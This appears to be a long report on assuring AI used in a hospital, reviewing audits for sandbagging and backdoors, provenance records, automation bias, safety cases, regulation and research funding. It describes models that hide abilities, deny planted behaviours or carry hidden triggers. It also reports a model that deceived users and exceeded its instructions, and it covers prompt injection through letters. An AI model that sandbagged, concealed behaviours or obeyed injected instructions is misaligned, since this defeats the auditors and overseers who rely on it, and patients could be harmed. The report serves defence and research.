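Auditors did much worse in a harder game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they hid some of their ability during tests. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had caught one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest models. In a second round of 80 person-hours, they were allowed to train the models and classified two correctly, one fewer than if they had called every model honest.

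Probes correctly pointed to one of the sandbagging models, but they also raised false alarms over harmless quirks, such as overuse of double negatives, which the opposing team had planted to confuse the auditors. Removing the sandbagging was again easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, while answers from other tests didn't work. The training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. To use this method against a backdoor, the hospital would need a correct example from the situation that triggers the backdoor, and it doesn't know what that situation is.

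This game had only one team of auditors and too few models to give a reliable success rate. Taylor and colleagues also let the opposing team train the deception directly into the models. This reasonably imitates a malicious vendor, but such deception may be harder to detect than a fault that arises by accident.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game thousands of times. They made 56 versions of an open model with 70 billion parameters. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the model further not to admit to it. The agent questioned a model, then made ten guesses at its planted behaviour, and succeeded if any was right.

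The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised that to 58.0% by using a second language model to write many varied openings for the model under investigation to continue. This tool did not examine the model's internals. Tools that read or changed activations had mixed effects. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in one group of models that was easier to audit, but lowered it by three or four percentage points in the groups with the strongest training against confession. Steering towards honesty reduced the overall rate to 22.3%, because the agent wasted time on false leads.

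One planted behaviour resembled a backdoor. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, and none of the tools that used internals helped. Another tool had the model write the user's side of the conversation. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs, because the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. A careful attacker could presumably train a model not to reveal its trigger when writing the user's side.

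*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results with three kinds of secret. One of the models gave advice suited to a female user while denying that it knew the user's gender. Methods that read the model's internals helped an auditor, but writing the first few words of its answer and letting it continue worked better.

Supporters of interpretability can fairly reply that the tools are young and that the agent used them badly. In one case, a sparse autoencoder found features about the format of programming tests in a model that cheated on such tests, but the agent still failed to guess the behaviour. The agent was also a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a newer one would probably do better. Supporters can also reply that models will learn to hide things from questioners, and that only their internals will then reveal what they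 hide. This may prove right, but the evidence so far is against it, because the tools that used internals also failed to help on the models that were hardest to question.

For the hospital's purposes, simple methods should come first, and a claim that some internal method works should include a comparison with them.

### Records of how a model was made

The other approach is to examine the model's provenance, a record of its origins that others can check, covering its data, code, training and later changes. DARPA lists several mechanisms for this, including cryptographic signatures, secure registries of components, reproducible training, and tests that compare the behaviour of one version with the next.

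The vendor computes a short fingerprint of the weights file and signs it. Anyone with the file can recompute the fingerprint and check the signature, which shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. Confirming that the vendor's servers are running the signed version is harder, because the hospital never receives the file and would need an auditor to check.

A vendor's signature doesn't show that a model was clean when it was signed, because the vendor may have backdoored the model itself or outsiders may have poisoned it without the vendor knowing. A list of training sources could include 250 poisoned documents without anyone noticing. Like a drug company's batch numbers, the list would be useful later, when somebody discovers that a source was bad and the vendor has to work out which of its models were trained on it.

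Reproducible training would give much stronger evidence. If an independent party runs the recorded code on the recorded data and gets the same weights, the record is probably true. For a large model, however, this would roughly double the cost of training. Cryptographic methods could let the vendor prove that it ran the computation correctly, so the buyer wouldn't have to repeat it, but producing the proof takes much more computation than the training itself.

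Because of the 2022 backdoor theorem, the record must also cover the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer could supply them, that the vendor could prove it drew them fairly, or that several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one is honest. They note that all this works best when the buyer chooses the training procedure and the vendor supplies only computing power. But the hospital is paying for the vendor's expertise, so it has no procedure of its own to hold the vendor to.

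Provenance records are also becoming harder to keep because AI agents now write code and generate training data for other models. DARPA wants records that separate the agents' contributions from people's. A funder could still get useful results from provenance fairly soon, because signing and registries need engineering and agreement on standards more than new science. Computationally efficient proofs of correct training are a research problem and would take longer.

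### What researchers still need to find out

It is hard to validate an explanation of a model when nobody knows the right answer. Researchers get around this by planting behaviours, but planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internals. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results can vary a lot with how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether gains from a tool carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, asks in its 2026 research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, what evidence would justify relying on a detector outside the settings in which researchers tested it. A funder could pay one group to plant behaviours by many different methods, including ordinary training on poisoned data, and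 other groups to look for them.

False alarms need much more attention. Suppose a probe catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary orders, and that one order in 100,000 is an attack. At 200 orders a day, the hospital would get two false alarms a day and one attack every 16 months, or about 1,000 false alarms for each attack. Cutting that to ten per attack would take a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. To confirm that rate, by the rule of three, the hospital would need about 30,000 ordinary orders without a single alarm. AuditBench can't measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses. Taylor and colleagues included honest models with odd habits, and the results were sobering enough that other tests should include such models too.

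Larger models are harder to search for hidden behaviour, but no harder to poison if the number of poisoned documents needed really does stay constant. Taylor's auditors spent 48 person-hours per model and still failed, and a vendor might update its model every month. Automated agents could make it practical to repeat audits with each update. Sparse autoencoders are less practical for this, since researchers generally have to train a new one for each model.

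Access may be the tightest limit on these methods. Outside auditors generally can't see the internals of a company's model before release, as Cywiński and colleagues note, so most of the methods described here are available only to the developer. Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic, is an author of all four auditing studies, and it would be reassuring if groups with no ties to a developer repeated them on commercial models. Some of the most successful methods need only permission to write part of the model's side of a conversation, which a vendor could grant by contract without giving full access to the weights. For the rest, a vendor could let auditors run their tools on its own servers and take away only the results. A funder could pay for one such arrangement, with behaviours planted in the model in advance, to test whether auditors with inside access catch anything that auditors without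 it miss.

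## Establishing justified trust in safety-critical uses

Even with every test, proof and audit now available, the hospital would still have to decide whether to use the model, and each clinician would then have to decide whether to trust its output for each order.

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, and a system is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance for a given task. Trust is justified when it follows the evidence of trustworthiness. A clinician with justified trust might accept a model's reading of an adult's wrist after a glance, but check its reading of an infant's skull closely because the vendor had tested few infants. She would be warier of both after an update. In their 2025 report on safety-critical systems, the National Academies want the public to know the risks and benefits of machine learning, but don't ask people to trust it broadly.

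### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a grade supposedly produced by an AI system. The first ten of these grades were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

The least experienced radiologists gave the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from about 82% to about 45%. The radiologists also under-relied on the advice, rejecting almost one in five correct suggestions.

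Nobody's health depended on these answers, and a hospital would be unlikely to buy a product that was wrong so often. Radiologists might look more carefully when the patients are real, but they might also look less carefully after a thousand correct suggestions than after ten. Either way, a clinician's approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, and telling clinicians to be more sceptical would probably make them reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

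Too little trust is also a problem. New Lines Institute's *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* argues that the difficulty of fitting machine learning into safety-critical uses has sharply limited its benefits.

### How engineers earn trust in ordinary systems

Airline passengers can't inspect the flight software, but their trust is well founded. According to 2022 figures cited by the National Academies, a person who took one jet flight a day could expect to fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

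Engineers establish trust in safety-critical systems through a fairly standard procedure. They list the ways the system could hurt someone and estimate how often each would occur and how severe it would be. They then write requirements that would bring the risk below a tolerable level, assign each requirement to a component, and divide the failures allowed for the whole system among the components. A separate team checks the components against their requirements. In many regulated sectors an outside body certifies the result, and later changes require further tests and often a new certificate.

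The hospital could draw up a failure budget in the same way. Suppose it will tolerate one patient harmed by a wrong order every ten years. At 200 orders a day, that is one order in 730,000. A clinician approves each draft and a pharmacist checks it again, so the rate of harm is

h = d × c × f,

where d is the share of drafts that are harmful, c is the share of those that clinicians miss, and f is the share of the remainder that pharmacists also miss. The table gives the largest d that fits the budget, and the trial the hospital would need, by the rule of three, to confirm it.

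| Clinicians miss | Pharmacists miss | Harmful drafts allowed | Trial with no harmful drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 7,300 | 4 months |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 36,500 | 18 months |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 182,500 | 7½ years |

A hospital would probably plan for the first row. Given the results of the mammogram experiment, the second row looks more realistic. The third could happen if pharmacists assume the clinician has already checked.

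### Where a learned component breaks the chain

Engineers can still do a hazard analysis when the model is opaque. They can work out the consequences of a wrong dose without knowing how the model chose it, and they can set a failure budget for the model as they would for a pump.

Engineers cannot trace a requirement into a machine learning model as they can in ordinary software, where "reject any dose above the ceiling" leads to particular lines of code and to tests of those lines. The National Academies say that a model's training examples serve as its specification, and that this specification will always be incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Engineers have to assume that the model will respond sensibly to cases that lie between its examples.

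The later steps then have much less information to draw on. The testing team can measure error rates, but it has no written specification to check the model against and must guess which patients the model will be used on. The National Academies describe imaging systems that developers trained at a university hospital and which made more errors elsewhere, for instance among military veterans or people in rural areas, because conditions that were rare in the training data were common there.

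The textbook chapter *Safety* recommends treating every model as an unreliable component and building a system that is safe anyway. Engineers treat valves and sensors this way, and it works well against accidents. However, the failure budget stops working against an attacker. Multiplying d, the number of harmful drafts, by the miss rates c and f is valid only if those rates apply to the harmful drafts that actually occur. An attacker can choose drafts that look plausible to both a clinician and a pharmacist, and can raise d by sending more letters.

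### The National Academies' findings and research agenda

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* is the most detailed attempt to identify the research needed to repair this chain. Open Philanthropy, which also helped fund the NSF's safety grants, paid for the study. The National Academies committee that wrote it covered physical systems such as vehicles, medical robots and power grids, not chatbots, and described what was known at the end of 2024.

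The committee found that machine learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures. Researchers mostly try to improve average accuracy on a fixed dataset, while safety engineers care about rare events. The committee concluded that current machine learning components fall short because they rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events and can't guarantee consistent performance across all the conditions they will meet. It also found that existing guidance for governing machine learning isn't enough on its own for safety-critical systems.

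The committee compares the best image classifier it cites, which labelled 97.0% of a standard test correctly, with a common requirement for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion. The classifier's 3% error rate is 30 million times higher. The comparison is loose, because the classifier's rate is per photograph and engineers often state the safety target per hour of operation, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

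Components tend to fail on the same inputs, as separately written versions of a program do, so redundancy improves safety less than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, six components that each erred 3% of the time would all err together less than once in a billion cases (0.03⁶ is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰). The committee still recommends adding different kinds of sensor, such as radar beside a camera.

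The committee's main proposal is to design by scenario. Engineers would divide the system's work into situations, including attacks, set an error target for each based on how much harm an error would do, and collect enough training data to meet it. For the hospital, one scenario might be an opioid order for a child with kidney disease. The vendor could no longer offset errors there with good results on adult wrists. A separate team would collect its own test data. Several teams might also write the requirements independently, since agreement between them would be some evidence that the requirements were right.

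This approach needs research that doesn't yet exist. The National Academies list ten gaps, which would mean roughly the following for the hospital:

| Gap | What filling it would give the hospital |
|---|---|
| Tools for specifying and collecting data | A statement of how many infant scans the model needs |
| Benchmark data for safety-critical tasks | Public test cases sorted by scenario and severity of harm |
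| Learning methods for scenarios | Low error rates on dangerous cases as well as on average |
| Detecting or preventing shortcuts | A check that the model isn't using the make of scanner as a sign of illness |
| Explanation methods that scale | A way to trace a wrong order to the training records behind it |
| Representing uncertainty in complex outputs | A margin of error for the outline of a tumour |
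| Calibrating that uncertainty | A "90% sure" that is right nine times in ten |
| Verification that scales, or alternatives to it | Proofs about models larger than today's tools can handle |
| Evaluating whole systems over their lives | Tests of the model, clinicians and pharmacy together, repeated after updates |
| Metrics and guardrails for particular tasks | A safety measure for drug orders in place of a general accuracy score |

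The gaps are very unequal. Conformal prediction already partly solves the problem of uncertainty by replacing a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a stated probability, such as 99%. A clinician can move on if the set for a scan contains only "fracture", but should look again if it contains three diagnoses. At 200 scans a day, a 99% guarantee still means that about two sets will omit the right answer. The guarantee is also an average over all patients, so the failures could occur mostly in children. It holds only if new patients resemble those the vendor used to set up the method, so it doesn't protect against an attacker.

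Evaluation of whole systems is much further behind. The National Academies call it "largely a green field" and say that researchers have hardly addressed resilience, a system's ability to recover from conditions nobody predicted. This may be the most important gap for a hospital that already knows its model will sometimes fail.

Some of the assumptions can't be checked before use. A careful designer would add a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike anything in training. To test the detector, engineers hold back some known novelties from training and count how many it catches. The result is valid only if future novelties resemble the known ones, and the National Academies accept that nobody can test this until the system is running.

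German researchers, advised by companies such as Bosch, Siemens and Volkswagen, had reached some of the same conclusions by 2021. SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023) criticizes research on adversarial examples for using threat models detached from real applications and mostly ignoring how much harm each error would do. A model that confuses two harmless rashes gets the same score as one that misses a melanoma. The roadmap suggests that protection against every small change may be too strict a goal, and that researchers should concentrate on changes that are both dangerous and likely to occur naturally. This focus is sensible for safety but risky for security, since an attacker isn't limited to likely changes.

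The National Academies wrote that large language models were not yet ready for safety-critical applications. The models have become far more capable since 2024, so that judgement may be outdated for some tasks. But the National Academies reached it partly because nobody could trace a large model's errors to their causes, and greater capability doesn't fix that.

### An assurance case for the hospital

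An assurance case puts all the evidence into one argument, so readers can see which claims have support. People usually call it a safety case when the main claim is about safety. The hospital's main claim could be that using the model will harm no more than one patient in ten years, whether by accident or through an attack. The hospital would argue that ordinary errors fit within the failure budget, conventional software rules out some kinds of harm, and attackers can't cause the rest.

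| Claim | Evidence | Doubt | Can present methods support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one draft in 36,500 is harmful on ordinary patients | An 18-month silent trial with no harmful drafts | The judges may miss errors, and an update resets the count | Yes, for a model that doesn't change |
| Clinicians and pharmacists together miss at most one harmful draft in 20 | A trial in which the hospital plants wrong drafts | Staff may check more carefully during a trial | Partly |
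| No order above the dose ceiling reaches a patient | Ordinary code that rejects such orders | The patient's recorded weight may be wrong | Yes |
| Hidden instructions can't send records to outsiders | Software that confines the model | Bugs or badly chosen policies | Largely |
| Hidden instructions can't change an order | Failed attempts by a red team | A better attacker may succeed | **No** |
| Nobody can cheaply alter a scan to reverse a finding | Failed adaptive attacks, and proofs for tiny changes | Larger changes, and cheaper attacks nobody has found | **No** |
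| The model has no backdoor | The vendor's records and detection programs | Detectors miss unfamiliar triggers | **No** |

The three claims marked "No" support the others. The silent trial and the planted errors provide evidence about ordinary drafts but little about drafts that an attacker has influenced.

Even strong support for every claim would leave more doubt than people expect. If the hospital were 95% confident in each of the seven claims, its confidence that all seven were true could be as low as 65%, because the seven 5% doubts can add up to 35%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) starts from this kind of difficulty. It points out that developers tend to state the main claim as a plain yes or no, though the evidence often can't support it unequivocally, and examines how much confidence to attach to it.

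The hospital could also make a weaker claim that it can defend, such as that an attack would affect few patients before somebody noticed. Suppose a senior doctor re-examines 20 randomly chosen orders a day using the original records. If an attack alters one order in 20, she has about a 64% chance of seeing an altered order on the first day, and about a 95% chance within three days. By then the attack would have altered about 30 orders. She would almost certainly miss an attack on one particular patient. This may be enough for a hospital whose main worry is mass sabotage or extortion, but a patient who might be targeted individually, such as a head of state, should have a different arrangement.

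### How AI developers use safety cases

Researchers have been urging AI developers to adopt the method. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that the developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. According to the comparison in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Anthropic's policy in 2025 committed the company to writing an "affirmative case" that it had identified and reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals.

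OpenAI went further on 28 September 2026, after shelving a model that deceived users about its actions and exceeded its instructions. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally, the documents would be safety cases. OpenAI called these an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

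The proposals themselves are practical. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of them:

- Developers should use partly trained versions of a model to attack the sandbox, the sealed environment that is meant to contain it.
- They should store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter later.
- A monitoring system should pause a run automatically when it detects misaligned behaviour.
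- Developers should track how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and set a level at which they would stop.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had already introduced, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to customers. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator TheZvi doubted that the September proposal would be enough but thought it would be far better than existing practice if OpenAI fully implemented it.

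The benefit to the hospital is indirect. The September guidelines cover training but not deployment, so they might prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face without providing any evidence about drug orders. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) and *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) both tie a safety case to the context in which the system is deployed. On that view, a developer cannot write the hospital's safety case and can at most supply some of the evidence.

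A more basic criticism is that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case but caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that analysts should instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

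AI developers are at least as exposed to this bias, since a finished model has cost a great deal and competitors are close behind. OpenAI did shelve a model because of its own test results, which counts against the most cynical reading. However, the only reviewers it names are an internal advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board. One remedy would be to pay a second team to try to refute the case, and to publish both documents. SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report v2.1* (2026), from a US systems engineering centre, similarly recommends that testing try to disprove safety assumptions.

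Some people doubt that developers will produce rigorous safety cases at all. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, written before OpenAI's proposal, found no company policy that clearly committed to them. It put the chance that companies would succeed in making them below 20% if AI that outperforms the best human experts arrived within four years, and didn't expect companies to hold back because they lacked a case. OpenAI has since shown more willingness to hold back than this implies, but only as an aspiration, not a commitment.

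### What regulators accept in aviation and medicine

The National Academies note that the US Federal Aviation Administration generally works with a manufacturer from early in development, while the US car safety regulator tends to get involved near the end. Under DO-178C, the main standard for conventional flight software, developers trace each requirement to code and tests. For the most critical software, the tests must also exercise every branch of the code. A neural network could meet this branch requirement without proving anything about how the network behaves, because its code is mostly a few loops of arithmetic and a handful of inputs would run all of it.

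In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance proposing that developers instead define the conditions in which the component will operate, show that the training data cover them, document the training, and measure how well the model does on new data. The guidance covered only models that the developer freezes before approval, so it left out systems that keep learning in service. It also left out reinforcement learning, which seems to exclude most current language models.

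Medical regulators accept learned components much more readily. Most AI devices reach the US market after the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The FDA can also approve a plan for specified future changes, which the manufacturer can then make without a new application. The regulator can tolerate weaker evidence partly because a clinician stands between the device and the patient. The National Academies observe that this differs from much safety-critical engineering, where a manufacturer has to show in advance that the system is safe without human intervention.

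| | Aviation | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| When the regulator gets involved | Early in development | Usually when the manufacturer applies to sell |
| Main evidence for a learned component | Defined operating conditions, data coverage, documented training, tests | Similarity to an existing device, accuracy on collected cases |
| Role of the human | Part of the system that engineers must analyse | Often the main safeguard |
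| Changes after approval | New evidence for each significant change | Allowed within a plan approved in advance |
| Left out | Learning in service and reinforcement learning, in the 2024 European guidance | Some decision-support software |

US law doesn't treat software as a medical device if it supports a clinician's decision and she can independently review the basis for its advice. Software that analyses medical images can't use this exemption, so the FDA would regulate the part of the hospital vendor's model that reads scans. The vendor might argue that the part that drafts orders from notes is exempt, but it would then have to explain how a clinician can review the basis for an opaque model's advice.

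Medicine's approach has probably brought useful tools to patients sooner than aviation's would have, since aviation's would exclude the hospital's model. But the medical approach relies on the step that Dratsch and colleagues found to be weak. Nobody can yet reliably estimate what it would cost to fool a model, so neither regulator can ask manufacturers for that estimate.

Aviation also learns more from its failures than AI does. The National Academies want makers of learned components to report accidents and near misses to an independent, publicly funded body, as airlines have long done. They also want experts to keep changing the test scenarios so that developers can't tune their systems to pass. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discusses how to combine compulsory reporting of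 serious events with voluntary reporting. AI developers are far from reporting incidents this systematically. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents it had not previously reported, one of them from 11 months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. A hospital would want to hear sooner than that if another customer had received a poisoned letter. OpenAI acknowledged that the industry has no common standard for such disclosures.

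### What an outside auditor would need

The hospital can't examine the vendor's model, so it depends on somebody who can. An auditor who sees only the assurance case can find holes in the argument, but she can't tell whether the vendor ran the tests it describes or left out those that went badly. She needs the test records to find that out, and she needs the model, with and without the filters around it, to repeat the tests. She also needs access to the weights and activations to look for a backdoor, and the training records to check where the model came from.

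Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment research, has said that decisions about AI development need evidence that people outside the companies can examine. OpenAI doesn't yet provide such evidence consistently. When it proposed capability limits for future models, it published scores for how well its models predict text. The scores come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on TechCrunch.

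Independent audit laws, such as Illinois's SB 315, could oblige developers to open their doors. The harder problem is what the auditor should do once inside. Two accountants who examine the same books should arrive at about the same profit, because they apply the same rules and can check each other's sums. Two red teams that examine the same model may report completely different attack rates. For an audit of security to mean as much as an audit of accounts, researchers would have to supply at least these:

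- a measure of security that competent auditors can reproduce
- a pass mark for each kind of use, since a model fit for sorting appointments may not be fit for drafting prescriptions
- a way to test the auditors themselves, for instance with planted flaws
- secure methods of inspecting weights and training data, so that the audit doesn't become a way to steal them
- rules for how much a developer can change a model before the audit expires

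Until then, auditors can mainly check procedure, such as whether a developer kept unalterable records, paused runs when its monitors raised an alarm and reported its incidents on time. This would be useful because companies have made many promises of this kind that outsiders can't currently verify. But buyers may mistake a certificate of good procedure for a certificate of security, in which case an audit law would increase trust in the model without making it more trustworthy.

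Companies may write the missing rules first. TheZvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI has argued standards could define what counts as high-quality evidence. The developers know the technology best, but they have an obvious interest in rules they already meet.

A funder could pay several teams to audit the same model separately, with the same access, before any law depends on such audits. If the teams disagreed about how secure the model was, regulators would know not to base a pass mark on the results yet.

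## How research agendas and budgets are organised

A researcher who wanted to run that comparison of auditing teams, or build a backdoor test that hospitals could use, would first need funding. At least eight current agendas cover part of the subject, but they divide it in different ways, and half of them come with no research money.

### Ways of dividing the subject

NIST's taxonomy sorts problems by attack, so the backdoor test would come under data poisoning. This is convenient for a defender who has a particular attack in mind, but it leaves no natural place for work that applies to all attacks, such as a way to measure the resources an attack would require.

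AI Forge, the programme that DARPA and NSF run with NIST's AI centre, organises its work mainly by research goal. DARPA's first list has fifteen challenges, five each for interpretability, control (getting a system to carry out what its operators intend) and adversarial robustness. A project to test models for backdoors could fit at least four of them: resilience to compromised training data, provenance, causal interpretability and credible benchmarks. A researcher could therefore apply under any of these, but the list doesn't show how much money will go to work on backdoors.

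An agenda can also follow the stages of a system's life. DARPA ordered its five control challenges roughly this way, from building a model that operators can steer to correcting its behaviour in use, and put evaluation last. This structure works well when different people are responsible for each stage, but less well for backdoors, because an attacker can plant one during training and leave it inactive until the model is in use.

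Other programmes divide their work by application. NIST and the nonprofit MITRE, for example, have one centre for manufacturing and another for critical infrastructure. This keeps researchers close to users, but a backdoor test for a hospital would be much the same as one for a bank. Two centres might therefore both fund it, or each might leave it to the other.

RAND and Irregular's research agenda is partly about institutions. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* lists four themes, including policy frameworks and coordination between government and industry. In these areas, the problem for researchers is finding someone who will give them access to a vendor's model.

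Some research agendas start from particular harms. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) describes the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that more than 100 researchers from 13 countries drew up in May 2026. Its advice to policymakers begins with AI-assisted cyberattacks, then turns to biological risks and child safety. The Paris Peace Forum, which organises international cooperation, is preparing its own roadmap with CeSIA, a French AI safety centre.

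| Agenda | Organising principle | Authors | Funder and money | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | Research goal | DARPA, NSF and NIST's AI centre, after a workshop with eight AI companies | US government; $750,000 to $3 million or more per project | Every six months |
| National Academies issue paper | Threats, defences and gaps in knowledge | National Academies | NSF; $250,000 for a meeting and the paper | One-off |
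| Challenge Fund | Threats to national security | UK AI Security Institute | UK government; £5 million | Not stated |
| Alignment Project | A single research goal | UK AI Security Institute | UK government, OpenAI, Microsoft and others; over £27 million | Not stated |
| *AI Security Priorities* | Institutions and tasks | RAND, Irregular and others | No research money | Not stated |
| Singapore Consensus | Type of risk | Over 100 researchers | No research money | Second edition in 2026 |
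| AI-Cyber Research Priorities Roadmap | Questions that fall between two fields | Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA, with researchers and funders | No research money | As the field changes |
| EU action plan | Evaluation, access and funding | European Commission | EU research programmes; total not stated | Not stated |

A research agenda can influence funders even if it has no budget of its own. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that the White House science office and NSF name AI assurance and security as priorities in the national research plan. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, suggests in its *Expert Survey* that where the US government won't pay for research directly, it could list the gaps as official priorities or offer tax incentives. These measures cost little, but they may not achieve much. The Paris Peace Forum cites evidence that even programmes that fund a chosen theme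 shift the direction of research only gradually, and by about as much as untargeted funding does.

### AI Forge

AI Forge has both a list and a budget, so it is the researcher's most likely US funder. Matthew Marge, who manages the programme at DARPA, wrote in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (2026) that each project would receive $750,000 to $3 million, or more, and last up to a year. Only US universities can lead projects. DARPA first asked each university for a single statement of what it could do and received nearly 130 responses. Short proposals and a pitch day come next. A forum of universities, AI companies and government officials will choose and manage the projects, with a nonprofit as administrator.

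The programme looks fairly small. DARPA expects "several" awards a year, and five would cost between $3.75 million and $15 million, less than it budgeted for XAI in a typical year. Griffin (2026), in *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*, says the total is undisclosed and guesses that 20 to 60 projects will run at once, which is hard to reconcile with "several". Griffin writes for a company that sells help with grant applications, so his guess deserves little weight. He also quotes DARPA's request, in which the agency expects participants to share their results with each other, preferably under open-source licences, which could let a hospital use a test that the Pentagon paid for.

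DARPA has revised the list quickly, as planned. By November 2026, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the page where universities apply, showed a second list with nine challenges instead of fifteen. The new list has a fourth thrust, AI assurance, which includes two subjects from the first list: checking scientific results that exceed human expertise, and justifying continued trust in a system for a particular mission. The new list also adds a challenge on controlling AI systems that do research by themselves.

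The second list describes outcomes more than techniques. Poisoned data, provenance and robustness benchmarks each had a challenge in June, but none of them appears in a title now. DARPA hasn't necessarily dropped these topics, since backdoors, for example, could come under "Sustain Secure and Available AI Through Compromise and Disruption". But a researcher who spent the summer on a proposal about detecting backdoors might now have to present it as one about recovering from them.

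One drawback of revising an agenda every six months is that a one-year project will outlast the list that justified it. The benefit is that DARPA can respond to a new kind of model within months, whereas IARPA took three years to broaden TrojAI. It would probably be better to revise some parts of the agenda more often than others. A challenge about AI agents may need rewriting twice a year, but in 2030 researchers will still need a reliable way to measure robustness.

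### Other US institutions

The research agenda closest to the hospital's problem doesn't seem to have been published yet. NSF asked the National Academies to hold a meeting on 20 and 21 April 2026 about measuring AI security, adapting existing security tools, and the risks in uses such as drug discovery and finance. NSF's *EAGER* grant of $250,000 covers the meeting and an issue paper with a research agenda. The National Academies' *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence* limits the paper mainly to securing AI systems and leaves aside AI as a tool for hackers or defenders. The National Academies still listed it as in progress on 20 August, eleven days before the grant was due to end.

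This paper is easily confused with another from the same institution. *Balancing AI Cybersecurity Risks and Defensive Opportunities in Laboratory Operations*, by Michelle Gaulin, describes a published National Academies consultation which concludes that AI will probably favour cyberattackers in the near term. That conclusion is useful to people who protect a hospital's network, but it doesn't help anyone judge the hospital's model.

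NIST's AI centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name adopts the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". CAISSI helps to run AI Forge, but its own work is mostly testing. In May 2026, when it was still called CAISI, it reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations under voluntary agreements with developers, who often supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed.

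According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the centre will look for backdoors in adversaries' systems. This might help a hospital that is considering a Chinese model, but a hospital with an American vendor would have to rely on guidelines that the centre helps to write and that vendors may ignore.

The centre is also small and unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, so its unpublished test results can't help buyers. Staff now report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials. Critics fear that this could mute the centre's findings, while others think it could bring the centre more attention and money. *US AI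 testing agency officials to move to White House*, from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there.

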